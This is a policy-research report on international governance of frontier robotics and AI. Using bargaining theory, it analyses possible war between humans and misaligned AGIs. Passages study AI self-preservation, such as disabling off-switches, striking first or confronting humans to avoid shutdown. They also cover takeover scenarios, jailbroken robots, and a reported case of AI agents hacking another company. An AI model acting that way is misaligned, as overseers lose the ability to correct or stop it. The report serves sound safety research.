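# International governance of frontier robotics and AI to reduce the risk of human-machine conflict

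## What human-machine conflict means and who could govern it

The central question in the international governance of advanced robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) is whether states should agree on common rules to prevent conflict between people and machines. Policy researchers have taken up the question because the two technologies are merging. AI companies build general-purpose models that write text, interpret images and carry out tasks on a computer, and robot makers have begun to use such models to control machines with arms, legs and wheels. Anyone who favours international rules has to show that the danger is real and that rules between states would reduce it more than national law, technical safeguards or deterrence could.

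Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year. Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot, a vehicle or a drone. Frontier robotics is narrower and covers robots that move about and handle objects in unstructured places, such as a home or a building site, under the direction of a general-purpose model. A robot taxi is embodied AI, but a welding arm that repeats one fixed path in a car factory is neither embodied AI nor frontier robotics. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) concede in *Embodied AI*, a review of the risks and of American, European and British policy, that the label "embodied AI" is partly a marketing device and that the machines descend from decades of ordinary robotics.

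### Four senses of conflict

People use the phrase "human-machine conflict" for four quite different things.

An accident happens when a machine hurts someone and nobody intended the harm. Perlo and colleagues imagine a group of robots that gets stuck in a physical jam and runs people over while trying to free itself. The cause might be a badly specified goal, a hardware fault or a failure to understand the scene.

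In a hijacking, a human adversary takes over a machine and turns it on other people. Researchers have shown that users can "jailbreak" some commercial four-legged robots, as they can chatbots, by wording a request so that the AI model ignores its safety restrictions. An attacker could do this to make such a robot run into a bystander.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The usual explanation for how this could happen is misalignment, which means that a system pursues goals its developers or users do not want. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. This was an early and limited form of loss of control, and the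 fear is of a version that people cannot reverse.

War here means a conflict in which humans and AI systems are opposing parties, each with its own aims and the means to fight for them. It has never happened, so the only examples are scenarios. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), describes one in which a misaligned AI directs robots against American infrastructure. War is easily confused with hijacking. The paper lists "human-AI-robot general warfare" among the possible effects, which sounds like a war between people and machines, but it appears under the threat from hostile states, so this report would class it as a hijacking on an enormous scale.

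Evidence for human-machine conflict in one sense is not evidence for it in another. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after workplaces introduced AI-controlled robots. If those reports are right, people need better protection around such machines, but injury counts don't show whether an AI system would resist being switched off. A jailbroken robot is evidence of poor security, and the hostility is the attacker's. The remedies also differ. An emergency stop button helps when a robot has pinned a worker to a wall, but it does little against an intruder who has disabled the button.

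These senses of conflict overlap in places. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a rogue AI agent and a hostile government could exploit the same software flaw, so fixing it would guard against both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a catastrophe requires neither consciousness nor intent to harm, and traces separate routes to it through misalignment, human misuse, organisational failure and competition between developers. The analysis is conceptual, so it helps distinguish these causes but not estimate how probable each one is.

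People usually take probabilities from surveys of AI researchers, which mix the senses of human-machine conflict together. The research group AI Impacts published its newest survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023 and had 1,580 respondents after screening, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio. AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances are to cause, in the English wording of the 2023 round, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. In the 2023 round, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median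 doubled while the mean hardly moved, as can easily happen when people answer in round numbers. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and the sample probably contains too few people from the frontier companies. Some researchers object to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he found many of the questions slanted towards existential risk, as Scientific American reported in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In a rival survey, researchers named their greatest worry in their own words, and only 3 per cent named an existential threat, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Both results can be true, since a person may give a disaster one chance in ten and still worry more about something else. The AI Impacts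 figure does not separate a machine revolt from a plague that someone designs with AI's help. On a separate question about the next thirty years, roughly 70 per cent of respondents saw cause for substantial or extreme concern in dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, against 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

Wording matters just as much for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly any intellectual task that a human can. A treaty whose duties began when AGI arrived would have no agreed starting date, because both definitions and forecasts vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. When AI Impacts asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply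 than people, its respondents' even-odds date was 2042. When it asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098, and Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the difference. In a small poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, 22.3 per cent thought that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

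### General-purpose models in robot bodies

A traditional industrial robot follows a program that an engineer wrote for one job. The newer approach uses the same method as chatbots. A language model splits text into small units called tokens and produces an answer by predicting one token after another. A vision-language-action model also predicts tokens, but its input combines camera images with an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and the tokens it predicts represent movements. The robot carries out the movement, the camera supplies a new image, and the cycle repeats.

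The model learns from large amounts of text and images before it controls a body, so it can handle objects and requests that nobody programmed in advance. Perlo and colleagues mention robots that unpacked groceries with little prior context. They also note that much of the training takes place in simulation, and that a model that performs well there often goes wrong in a real room. Roboticists call this the reality gap.

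Under this design, a robot's abilities depend on its body and its AI model, which its owner acquires separately. The body limits how far the robot can reach, how finely it can grip, and how much computing power it carries. The model determines how much of that capacity the robot can use, and the maker can replace the model over the internet. Suppose a new household robot can fold laundry and carry trays. Two years later, a better model might enable it to use power tools or open a locked cabinet, with the same hardware and no new sale. This is what Vermeer and colleagues mean when they describe millions of robots as potentially "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary.

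Even an update without hostile intent can cause trouble for a regulator. An inspector who approves a robot before sale has tested one combination of body and model, and the approval may mean little after the next update. Perlo and colleagues make the related criticism that current robot rules are poorly suited to machines that act with high autonomy and keep learning. If a hundred thousand robots run the same model, they also share its flaws, though the maker can repair them all overnight with another update.

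China produced more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and expects to produce more than 100,000 in the full year, according to an industry ministry briefing reported by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). For the whole of 2025, the Berlin institute MERICS counts only 12,800, and the consultancy Adamas Intelligence (2026) about 20,000. Makers worldwide shipped only about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than 97 per cent of them from Chinese companies, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). Unsold stock, robots that makers keep for their own use and a looser definition of "humanoid" could each account for part of the gap between production and shipments, so the ministry's number is not a reliable count of robots at work among people.

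Even the larger number is small compared with the 556,000 industrial robots that China built in 2025. MERICS also quotes the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, who estimated that humanoids in Chinese factories were only half as efficient as human workers. The millions of robots that Vermeer and colleagues describe also include autonomous cars, drones, and household and business machines. So there are already many machines that a hijacker might want, but still few general-purpose robots that an AI system could use instead of relying on people for physical work. The number of humanoids is growing quickly, though, and TechNode gives a projection of 500,000 shipments in 2030.

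### Forms of governance

Vermeer and colleagues want governments to start building institutions now because, they argue, it will probably be too late once the technology has arrived. But their proposals are mostly national. They would have robots designed for safety from the start and for specialised work, mandate levels of security, and ban combinations of capabilities that carry too much risk, all of which the United States could do by itself. They also suggest that the United States might counter China's efforts to dominate the robot market, which is closer to rivalry than to joint rule-making. Their argument supports building institutions but does not show that these need to be international, and the benefit of international involvement varies between forms of governance.

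A binding treaty is a written agreement between states that they must keep under international law. The closest domestic equivalent is a statute, which a parliament can repeal as soon as a foreign competitor pulls ahead. A treaty lets a government accept limits on condition that its rivals accept them too. This advantage depends on verification, the methods parties use to check each other's compliance, and it disappears if an important state does not join.

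An agency is a standing body with staff and a mandate. A national agency can license developers and inspect laboratories on its own territory. An international agency can send inspectors who are independent of the states involved, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Inspections would matter more if the strongest systems never reached the market, because rules that apply only to products on sale would not cover them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

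Technical standards specify how a product must behave or how a laboratory should test it. China's industry ministry, for example, has proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids that would give each robot a tamper-proof identifier. When many countries adopt the same standard, a maker can pass one test for all of them and gains nothing by moving between them in search of an easier one. Perlo and colleagues favour industry-led standards as a stopgap until legislation and international agreements, which take longer, are in place. Standards are best suited to preventing accidents, because the makers who must comply usually want to avoid accidents too. They can also make robots harder to hijack, although hijackers have not agreed to follow them.

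An export control requires a seller to obtain a licence before shipping certain goods abroad. From 29 December 2026, China will require licences for some legged robots and for specified joints, software and technologies. Because Chinese companies ship nearly all the world's humanoids, this national measure can restrict foreign buyers without other countries' cooperation. Most supplier countries lack that power because a buyer they refuse will go elsewhere, so they would gain from agreeing on a common list of controlled goods. Export controls restrict customers abroad but do not limit what the exporting state itself can build.

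Two governments can also reach an understanding, for instance to warn each other when an AI system causes an incident across a border. Such a warning is meant to keep the other government from mistaking a malfunction for an attack, so national law is no substitute. A bilateral understanding is quicker to conclude than a multilateral treaty, but it does not bind other countries.

Norms are shared expectations about conduct without legal force, such as the expectation that a person, not a machine, decides whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Within a country, a norm may be part of a professional code or military custom. Between countries, it gives governments a shared basis for criticising a state that breaks it. Such a norm takes little effort to set up but may deter little. International governance of robots has so far produced little more than discussion. Apart from a United Nations resolution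 that opened discussions on lethal autonomous weapons, Perlo and colleagues see a "policy vacuum" on the safety of embodied AI.

All of these instruments apply to governments, companies and engineers, who can make promises and be penalized for breaking them. That is enough for accidents and hijackings, and perhaps for loss of control, where the rules would bind developers before anything goes wrong. In a war between humans and AI systems, the other party would be the AI systems themselves, and no treaty or agency gives them a way to make promises that people could rely on.

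## Theory: why humans and AI systems might fail to reach a peaceful bargain

A war between people and AI systems would destroy things that both sides wanted, so both would have a reason to settle beforehand. Anyone who predicts such a war has to explain why the two sides would fail to settle. Political scientists have long studied the same question about wars between states. Much of the formal work starts from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asks how two sides could go to war even if their leaders were rational and considered what they would lose by fighting.

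### The bargaining range

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A loses a and B loses b from the fighting, in the same units as the prize. On average, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B.

A prefers peace if its share is larger than p − a. B prefers peace if it keeps more than 1 − p − b, which means A's share must be smaller than p + b. Every split that gives A between p − a and p + b is therefore better than war for both sides. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width, a + b, is the total loss that the two sides avoid by not fighting.

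In Fearon's example, two people can agree on how to split 100 dollars, or each can pay 20 dollars to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth 30 dollars to each on average, so both do better with any split from 31–69 to 69–31.

A change in the odds of winning shifts the bargaining range but doesn't eliminate it. If AI systems would win a war with probability 0.9, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.05 of what is in dispute by fighting, the AI systems should end up with between 0.85 and 0.95 of it. People would hate that settlement but still prefer it to war. An AI system's expectation of winning therefore doesn't by itself explain why it would fight, because a good chance of winning gives it reason to demand a lot and gives people an equally good reason to concede.

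The result assumes that there is a true probability that A would win, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize. Critics usually dispute the last assumption, since two princes cannot split a throne. Fearon replies that money or concessions on other matters can compensate the side that goes without, and that even Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that a bargaining range exists even when the prize cannot be divided. The sides could draw lots, with each having the same chance of winning as in a war, and avoid the losses from fighting. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

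If a better deal always exists, something must stop the sides from finding it or from trusting it.

### Disagreement about who would win

The calculation so far used a single p, but the two sides may estimate A's chance of winning differently. A will accept no less than its own estimate minus a, and B will concede no more than its estimate plus b, so no peaceful split exists if A's estimate exceeds B's by more than a + b. For example, if a and b are both 0.05, and A puts its chance at 0.6 while B puts it at 0.45, A demands at least 0.55 and B offers at most 0.50. This information failure occurs only when each side rates its own chances higher than its opponent does. If each rates its own chances lower, the range of acceptable splits is wider than under a shared estimate.

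If two rational sides disagree about their chances in a war, each must know something the other does not, because the same evidence should lead them to the same estimate. Both would gain by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that they also have a reason to lie. A side gets better terms if its rival believes it is strong, whether or not it is, so the rival learns nothing from a claim of strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but it could not prove this without revealing how it meant to fight.

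The sides can also agree on the odds of winning and still misjudge each other's willingness to fight. If A does not know how much B wants to avoid war, A's best demand usually carries some risk of refusal. B can show resolve by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but this may start the war B was trying to prevent.

Historical support for this explanation is mixed. If secret strength often caused war, leaders should become less hopeful of victory when a rival refuses to back down, but Fearon knew of no clear case of this. He allows that the difficulty of judging a complicated world may matter more than secrets. Powell adds that the sides in long civil wars come to know each other well and still keep fighting. He also points to Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it learned more about what Hitler wanted.

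### Promises that a stronger side would not keep

Two sides can agree about everything and still go to war if one is about to become much stronger. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not measured.

In a simple model, humans and AI systems divide a prize worth 1 every year. Each year's prize is valued at 0.9 times the previous year's, which economists call a discount factor of 0.9, so receiving the whole prize every year forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the two sides fight a war, the winner takes the whole prize every year from then on. Humans would win a war today with probability 0.8, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by the equivalent of 0.05 a year. War now is therefore worth (0.8 − 0.05) × 10 = 7.5 to the humans.

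Suppose the humans' chance of winning will drop to 0.3 next year and stay there. This year, the AI side can offer them at most the whole prize, worth 1. From next year, it could get 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65 a year by fighting, so it will never leave the humans more than 0.35 a year. Getting 0.35 a year from next year onward is worth 0.9 × 0.35 × 10 = 3.15 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 3.15 = 4.15 to the humans, which is less than they can expect from attacking now.

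If the humans' chance of winning drops only to 0.7, the same calculation gives peace a value of 1 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.75, slightly more than war. This is the most that peace could be worth to them, because it assumes they get the best terms the AI side could accept. Fearon instead assumes that the side that has grown stronger makes the later offers and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. The humans would then receive 0.65 a year, so peace would be worth 6.85 and they would attack in this case too.

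| Humans' chance of winning from next year | Peace on the best later terms | Peace on the worst later terms | War now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.15 | 3.25 | 7.50 |
| 0.70 | 7.75 | 6.85 | 7.50 |
| 0.78 | 8.47 | 7.57 | 7.50 |

In every row, there is a deal that both sides would prefer to war. If the humans received 0.8 every year, they would have 8 and the AI side 2, compared with 7.5 and 1.5 if they fought now. The AI side would accept that deal today, but next year it would be strong enough to insist on new terms, and the humans can foresee this. This commitment problem can arise without malice or mistakes, and even if the humans don't expect an attack. In Fearon's account, the declining side fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

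The speed of the change matters more than its total size. If the humans' chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3 as before, but over twenty years, by 0.025 a year, the AI side can keep them from attacking in the first year by leaving them 0.975 of the prize, even if they expect the worst terms afterwards. Each later year is easier. If the whole fall came in one step, the AI side would have to give them 5.25 times the prize to prevent an attack, which is more than it has to offer.

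Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power also underlie other failures of commitment. One is the surprise attack. Two gunslingers may both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and no one can enforce a truce. In the notation above, peace cannot sustain itself if striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a side's chance of winning by more than a + b. Another is a dispute over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands partly because it expected him to use them to press for more.

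Historians have often found this kind of motive. A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more careful about 1914. He thinks fear of Russia's growth made Germany more willing to risk a war but did not cause the war by itself.

### Applying the model to AI systems

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies this theory to AI. He considers only AGIs that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly as much power as humanity. He grants that most conflicts end without violence, but argues that the usual causes of peace may be missing between humans and such AGIs. He concludes that war is relatively likely.

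He first argues that each side's chance of winning a war would be hard to measure. Developers test AI systems on benchmarks, many of which are multiple-choice exams, and nobody knows how to turn an exam score into a chance of winning a war. States can learn from past wars and count each other's tanks. A war between humans and AI would have no precedent, and the two sides might fight over data and networks more than over land. Some familiar weapons would be useless against AI, since a virus that kills people does not harm computers.

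AI systems are also hard to interpret. A system's plans emerge from a training process that rewards success, not from instructions that engineers write, so its makers can't simply read them in the system. A system may behave predictably in testing and then do something new elsewhere.

Both sides might find the outcome of a conflict hard to predict but still reach the same vague estimate, so unpredictability alone is not an information failure. Goldstein recognises this and offers three reasons why the estimates would differ: AIs and humans may analyse evidence differently, humans may be overconfident, and each side may bluff.

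Differences in reasoning only weakly support his conclusion, because they could just as easily make both sides too pessimistic. Overconfidence supports it better, because wars result from too much optimism. People who regard AI systems as mere tools may put the systems' chance of winning at zero. If war would cost each side 0.05, they would then concede no more than 0.05. A system that put its own chance at 0.2 would want at least 0.15, so no bargain would satisfy both sides. Bluffing makes agreement even harder, and an AI system would also face a more severe form of Japan's problem in 1904. The obvious way for it to correct people's low estimate of its chances is to show what it can do, but a convincing demonstration might lead them to switch it off.

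Goldstein gives three reasons to expect rapid shifts in power. First, research on scaling laws has found that language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, so he expects them to keep improving. Second, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and he thinks sudden shifts in power may be among the most dangerous because gradual change is easier to bargain over. Third, AI systems may increasingly improve AI systems, so that each gain speeds up the next.

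These are reasons to expect better AI, but p, the chance of winning a war, also depends on who controls the power stations, chip factories and weapons, and people would have AI tools of their own to defend themselves with. A sudden jump in a model's ability to write software might change p a great deal or hardly at all. The conclusion depends on a link between AI capability and p that is so far a plausible guess.

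Some of the likely disputes would be about power itself. Goldstein gives two examples, an AI system's freedom to improve itself and the off-switch. A system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, so the deal undermines itself, much as ceding its islands might have weakened Finland. He thinks self-improvement allows no obvious compromise either, because even limited improvement shifts power. That seems too pessimistic. Fearon notes that such disputes lead to war only if even the smallest possible concession would greatly change the odds of winning, and people could allow self-improvement in small, supervised steps. An off-switch is harder to divide, since it either works or doesn't. It also gives each side a reason to act first, because people who press it first may win outright and a system that disables it first may avoid being shut down.

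Finally, Goldstein uses a game to model how a war might escalate once it has begun. Each side chooses limited or total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If they choose differently, the side that chose total war gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side does best by matching the other's choice, so its decision depends on what it expects the other to do.

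Human enemies have often limited their wars with the help of what the strategist Thomas Schelling called focal points, conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to notice. Examples include a coastline and the difference between nuclear and ordinary explosives. Many of these lines work because both sides have similar things to lose, such as cities, civilians and prisoners, and can retaliate in kind. AI systems may have no civilians or borders, and their data centres may be inside human cities, where people could not bomb them without killing other people.

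Fearon doubted that pure coordination problems of this type cause wars, because two sides that would both gain from restraint can talk to each other. His objection is weaker here because Goldstein uses the game to explain why a war would escalate, and talking helps only if there is some comparable limit to discuss. Still, this part of Goldstein's argument gives no reason to think that a war would start.

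### When fighting would pay

In the Phys.org article *Is violent AI-human conflict inevitable?*, Appell (2025) quotes Goldstein as saying that conflict becomes rational for AGIs once they control enough resources for their chance of success to outweigh the advantage humans get from designing them with a way to shut them down.

In the bargaining model, this condition marks when an AI system would become dissatisfied with what it has, which does not necessarily lead to war. Powell calls a state dissatisfied when it would rather fight than accept the status quo, and with full information its rival would always rather make concessions than fight. An AI system that owned nothing would be dissatisfied as soon as it expected to gain more from fighting than it would lose, which might be very early. Whether it fought would depend on whether people noticed its dissatisfaction, whether they offered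 it anything, and whether it could trust the offer. Control of resources raises the stakes, but war would still require an information failure or a commitment problem.

The same gap appears in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), which works out when an AGI gains more by confronting humans than by complying with them. That depends on how much the AGI values future rewards, how likely humans are to shut it down, and how much it would lose through confrontation. For example, a system with a discount factor of 0.99 that faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown in each period can expect rewards worth about 50 periods. Without that risk it could expect 100, so it might accept large losses to remove it. The paper concludes that a capable and far-sighted AGI will confront humans by default unless strong alignment or institutions prevent it. But the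 basic choice it analyses is between compliance and confrontation, whereas Fearon asked why the two sides would not agree on something in between, such as a promise not to shut the system down as long as it stayed within certain limits.

### Objections

Some people who worry about AI think this approach assumes too equal a contest. If AI systems became vastly stronger than humanity, they would no more negotiate with us than we do with ants. Goldstein accepts this and restricts his argument to a wide middle band of capability. The model gives the same result at the extreme. If AI systems would win a war with probability 0.99 and lose the equivalent of only 0.001 of the prize by fighting, they would accept no less than 0.989 of it, leaving humanity about 1 per cent at most. If the prize were very large, that might still be enough for a decent life, but the stronger side would gain so little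 from keeping the peace that a minor problem could end it.

Faster improvement in AI systems makes the commitment problem worse, but it also means they pass sooner through the middle band where bargaining makes sense. If self-improvement is as explosive as Goldstein fears, the period his theory describes might be very short, and the bargaining would have to happen before it, while people still have most of the power.

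A related worry is that war might not harm anything the AI side cares about. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) distinguishes conflict that is harmful by the AGIs' own standards from conflict that is harmful only by ours. A system that kept copies of itself in many places might lose thousands of machines without losing anything it valued. Its loss from war, a, would be close to zero. The bargaining range would be narrower but would still exist, because humans would give up as much as b to avoid a war. The range would vanish only if the system gained more from the fighting itself than humans lost by it.

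Others object that there is no "AI side". Thousands of different systems, made by rival companies, have no common government and perhaps no common interests. Goldstein replies that AI systems could build up collective action, for example through strikes, then pooled funds, then forces for mutual protection. He adds that they could fight without a government, as rebels do, and that most wars today are civil wars. This shows that disunited AI systems could be dangerous, but the simple two-player model fits them less well. When there are many AI systems, they are less likely to win together, and peace is harder to make because no system can promise anything on behalf of the others.

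Humanity is also made up of several players. Goldstein told Appell that he would expect the US government to nationalise OpenAI if its models did half of the work in the American economy. The strongest AI systems would then belong to rival states, and a government might well prefer to ally with its own AI systems rather than join other states in a common human front. Any resulting war would be fought between states, using AI.

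The deepest objection is that the problem is conflicting goals, which good engineering could remove. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that AI has not gone through natural selection, so it needs no survival instinct and can serve whatever goals we set. Goldstein answers that developers don't set goals directly, and that even without a survival instinct, a system will pursue almost any goal better if it has more power and stays switched on. This reply is sound, but it shows only that power would be useful to such a system. Whether power is worth a war also depends on how much the system would lose by fighting.

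Alignment would help if it succeeded. *Formal Analysis* finds that confrontation is no longer worthwhile when the system's objectives count harm to humans as a very large loss (a very large a in Fearon's terms). But people would also have to know that alignment had succeeded. A government that could not tell an aligned system from one that was biding its time would still face the same falling odds, and might attack a machine that would never have hurt anyone.

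Optimists can also point out that rivals seldom fight. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses examples from nature to argue that powerful agents with different goals mostly end up in mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference, and finds no reason to expect a different pattern between humans and AGI. Goldstein offers his three causes as such a reason. Animals that share a habitat have usually had many generations to adapt to each other, and none doubles its strength in a year. But the causes he names are also common in human affairs, and most disputes between states still end without war.

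Fearon's model can identify what makes a war between humans and AI systems more or less likely, but it doesn't give a probability, so Goldstein's "relatively likely" is a judgement added to the model. *War Is in the Error Term*, a critique of Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis leads to fighting is close to random. Fearon concedes that secrets and the lack of an enforcer are always present in international politics, so they cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not.

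### From the model to rules

To reduce information failures, Goldstein recommends war games, better tests of the capabilities that matter in a conflict, more research on interpreting AI systems, and systems that analyse evidence more as humans do. To reduce power shifts, he would limit how fast AI capabilities grow and restrict the use of AI to improve AI. To create focal points, he suggests a clear line between civilian and military AI and a territory for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica. He would also give AI systems a stake in peace through trade, democratic institutions and legal rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, develops this last proposal at length.

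The remaining inferences in this section are not Goldstein's, though they use the same model. They concern what international rules would have to achieve.

Measurements would have to be shared, because a government that tests an AI system in secret improves its own estimate and may widen the gap between that estimate and everyone else's. Results from a body that several governments trust would do more to bring the estimates together, and people could also show those results to the AI system. But better measurement cannot solve a commitment problem, and might make one worse. The humans in the example attacked because they knew exactly how far their chances were about to fall. If people had a reliable forecast of a sudden jump in AI power but no means of slowing it, the forecast could provoke the attack that measurement was supposed to prevent.

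For that reason, measurement should be combined with limits on growth. The arithmetic supports limiting the size of each increase in capability rather than setting a fixed ceiling. A fall from 0.8 to 0.3 ruled out peace when it took one year but not when it took twenty. In practice, developers might have to pause after each large increase until others had tested the system and strengthened their defences. Such a limit would fail if it bound only some of the leading developers, which raises the separate problem of races between states.

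The hardest part of reaching a peaceful bargain is making credible commitments. States struggle to do this because no higher authority can enforce their agreements, and the same would hold between humans and AI systems. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an essay last revised in July 2026, suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make binding commitments that humans cannot, and use them in bargaining with each other. That would be somewhat reassuring if people could check the commitments, but they could not do so with systems that nobody can interpret.

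An older way to make a promise believable is to give up the means of breaking it. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by handing over some of the sources of its new strength, because this avoids an attack while it is still weak. In the European balance of power, states that won territory sometimes let their rivals take compensating gains. Compute is a source of strength that people can, at least in principle, count and withhold, so a cap on the chips available to an AI system could replace a promise from it. Humans would also have to keep their side of the bargain, because an AI system has little reason to accept limits if any government can switch it off next year anyway. A treaty that bound many governments would be harder to break on a whim than one president's promise.

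Powell describes another route to war, in which a state attacks because deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat once. If containing powerful AI systems took a large share of national income every year, some government would eventually reason the same way. Cheap, dependable monitoring would weaken the case for attacking, even if nobody came to trust the machines.

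## Theory: legal rights for AI systems as a way to keep the peace

Monitoring and limits on computing power are meant to make an attack less tempting. People could also try to make peace more valuable, so that whoever broke it would lose more than they gained. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, whose theory of war the previous section described, propose doing this by giving AGIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. The purpose is to protect people, and the argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

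The proposal is for the same misaligned, moderately powerful AGIs as Goldstein's theory of war, which might defeat people but could also lose badly.

### Why each side attacks

Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. The owner may copy, retrain or delete it, and courts and police will back the owner against anyone who interferes. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the owner gains by switching. The old system can't pursue its goals once it is gone, so it has a reason to resist, and if it does, the government will probably side with the owner. The owner keeps the profit from the switch but shares the risk of conflict with everyone else.

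Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For an AI system, it means anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. Both would aim for a permanent result, because a partly defeated opponent could recover and attack later.

| | AI side attacks | AI side ignores humans |
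|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | Humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore the AI side** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AI 3,000 |

If the AI side leaves humans alone, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If the AI side attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI side. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back.

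Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size. It assumes that a successful attacker gains a lot, that it is better to strike than to be struck, and that two attacks destroy more than one. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, including one in which each side would keep the peace if it expected the other to. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That makes it a good test of a remedy, but it also means the payoff table is an assumption about how humans and AI systems would start out, not evidence that they would fight.

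Threatening the AI side with punishment doesn't help in this game. A system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

### Why protection from deletion is not enough

Some philosophers think AI systems may become able to suffer and want to give them rights against the worst treatment, such as needless deletion. Salib and Goldstein ask whether these "wellbeing" rights would also make people safer. Humans could still force a system to work for them but would have to treat it somewhat better. In the example, this moves 1,500 of the humans' 5,000 to the AI side. The AI side then gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, so it obeys. Humans get 3,500 by exploiting it, still more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

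With these numbers, the wellbeing right keeps the peace, but narrowly. The AI side must receive more than 1,000 and humans must keep more than 3,000, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no wellbeing right could solve it.

Such a right is also hard to make credible. Anything it gives AI systems is taken from people, so people always have a reason to repeal it. That reason grows if they expect AI systems to become stronger, which is the commitment problem again. An AI system that foresees the repeal has the same incentives as in the first game.

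### How trade changes the calculation

Contracts are different because both parties gain from them. Without courts, a buyer does best by taking the goods and not paying, and a seller does best by taking the money and not delivering. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade, and each gets a payoff of 1 in the paper's example. Once a court can make a cheater pay damages, cheating brings only 2 and an honest trade brings 3, so both keep the bargain.

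Humans and AI systems could make ordinary bargains, but they could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. An AI system might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Property rights would let the system keep what it earned, and the right to sue would stop people from threatening to wreck the system to get better terms.

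Salib and Goldstein argue that each side can gain more from trade than from an attack, because an attack happens only once and trade can continue indefinitely. If each trade is worth 3 to each side and an attack is worth 5,000, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking.

That sum leaves out discounting. In a footnote, they say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. This is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of trades starting at 3 adds up to 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a year and the previous section's discount factor of 0.9, trading forever would be worth 30.

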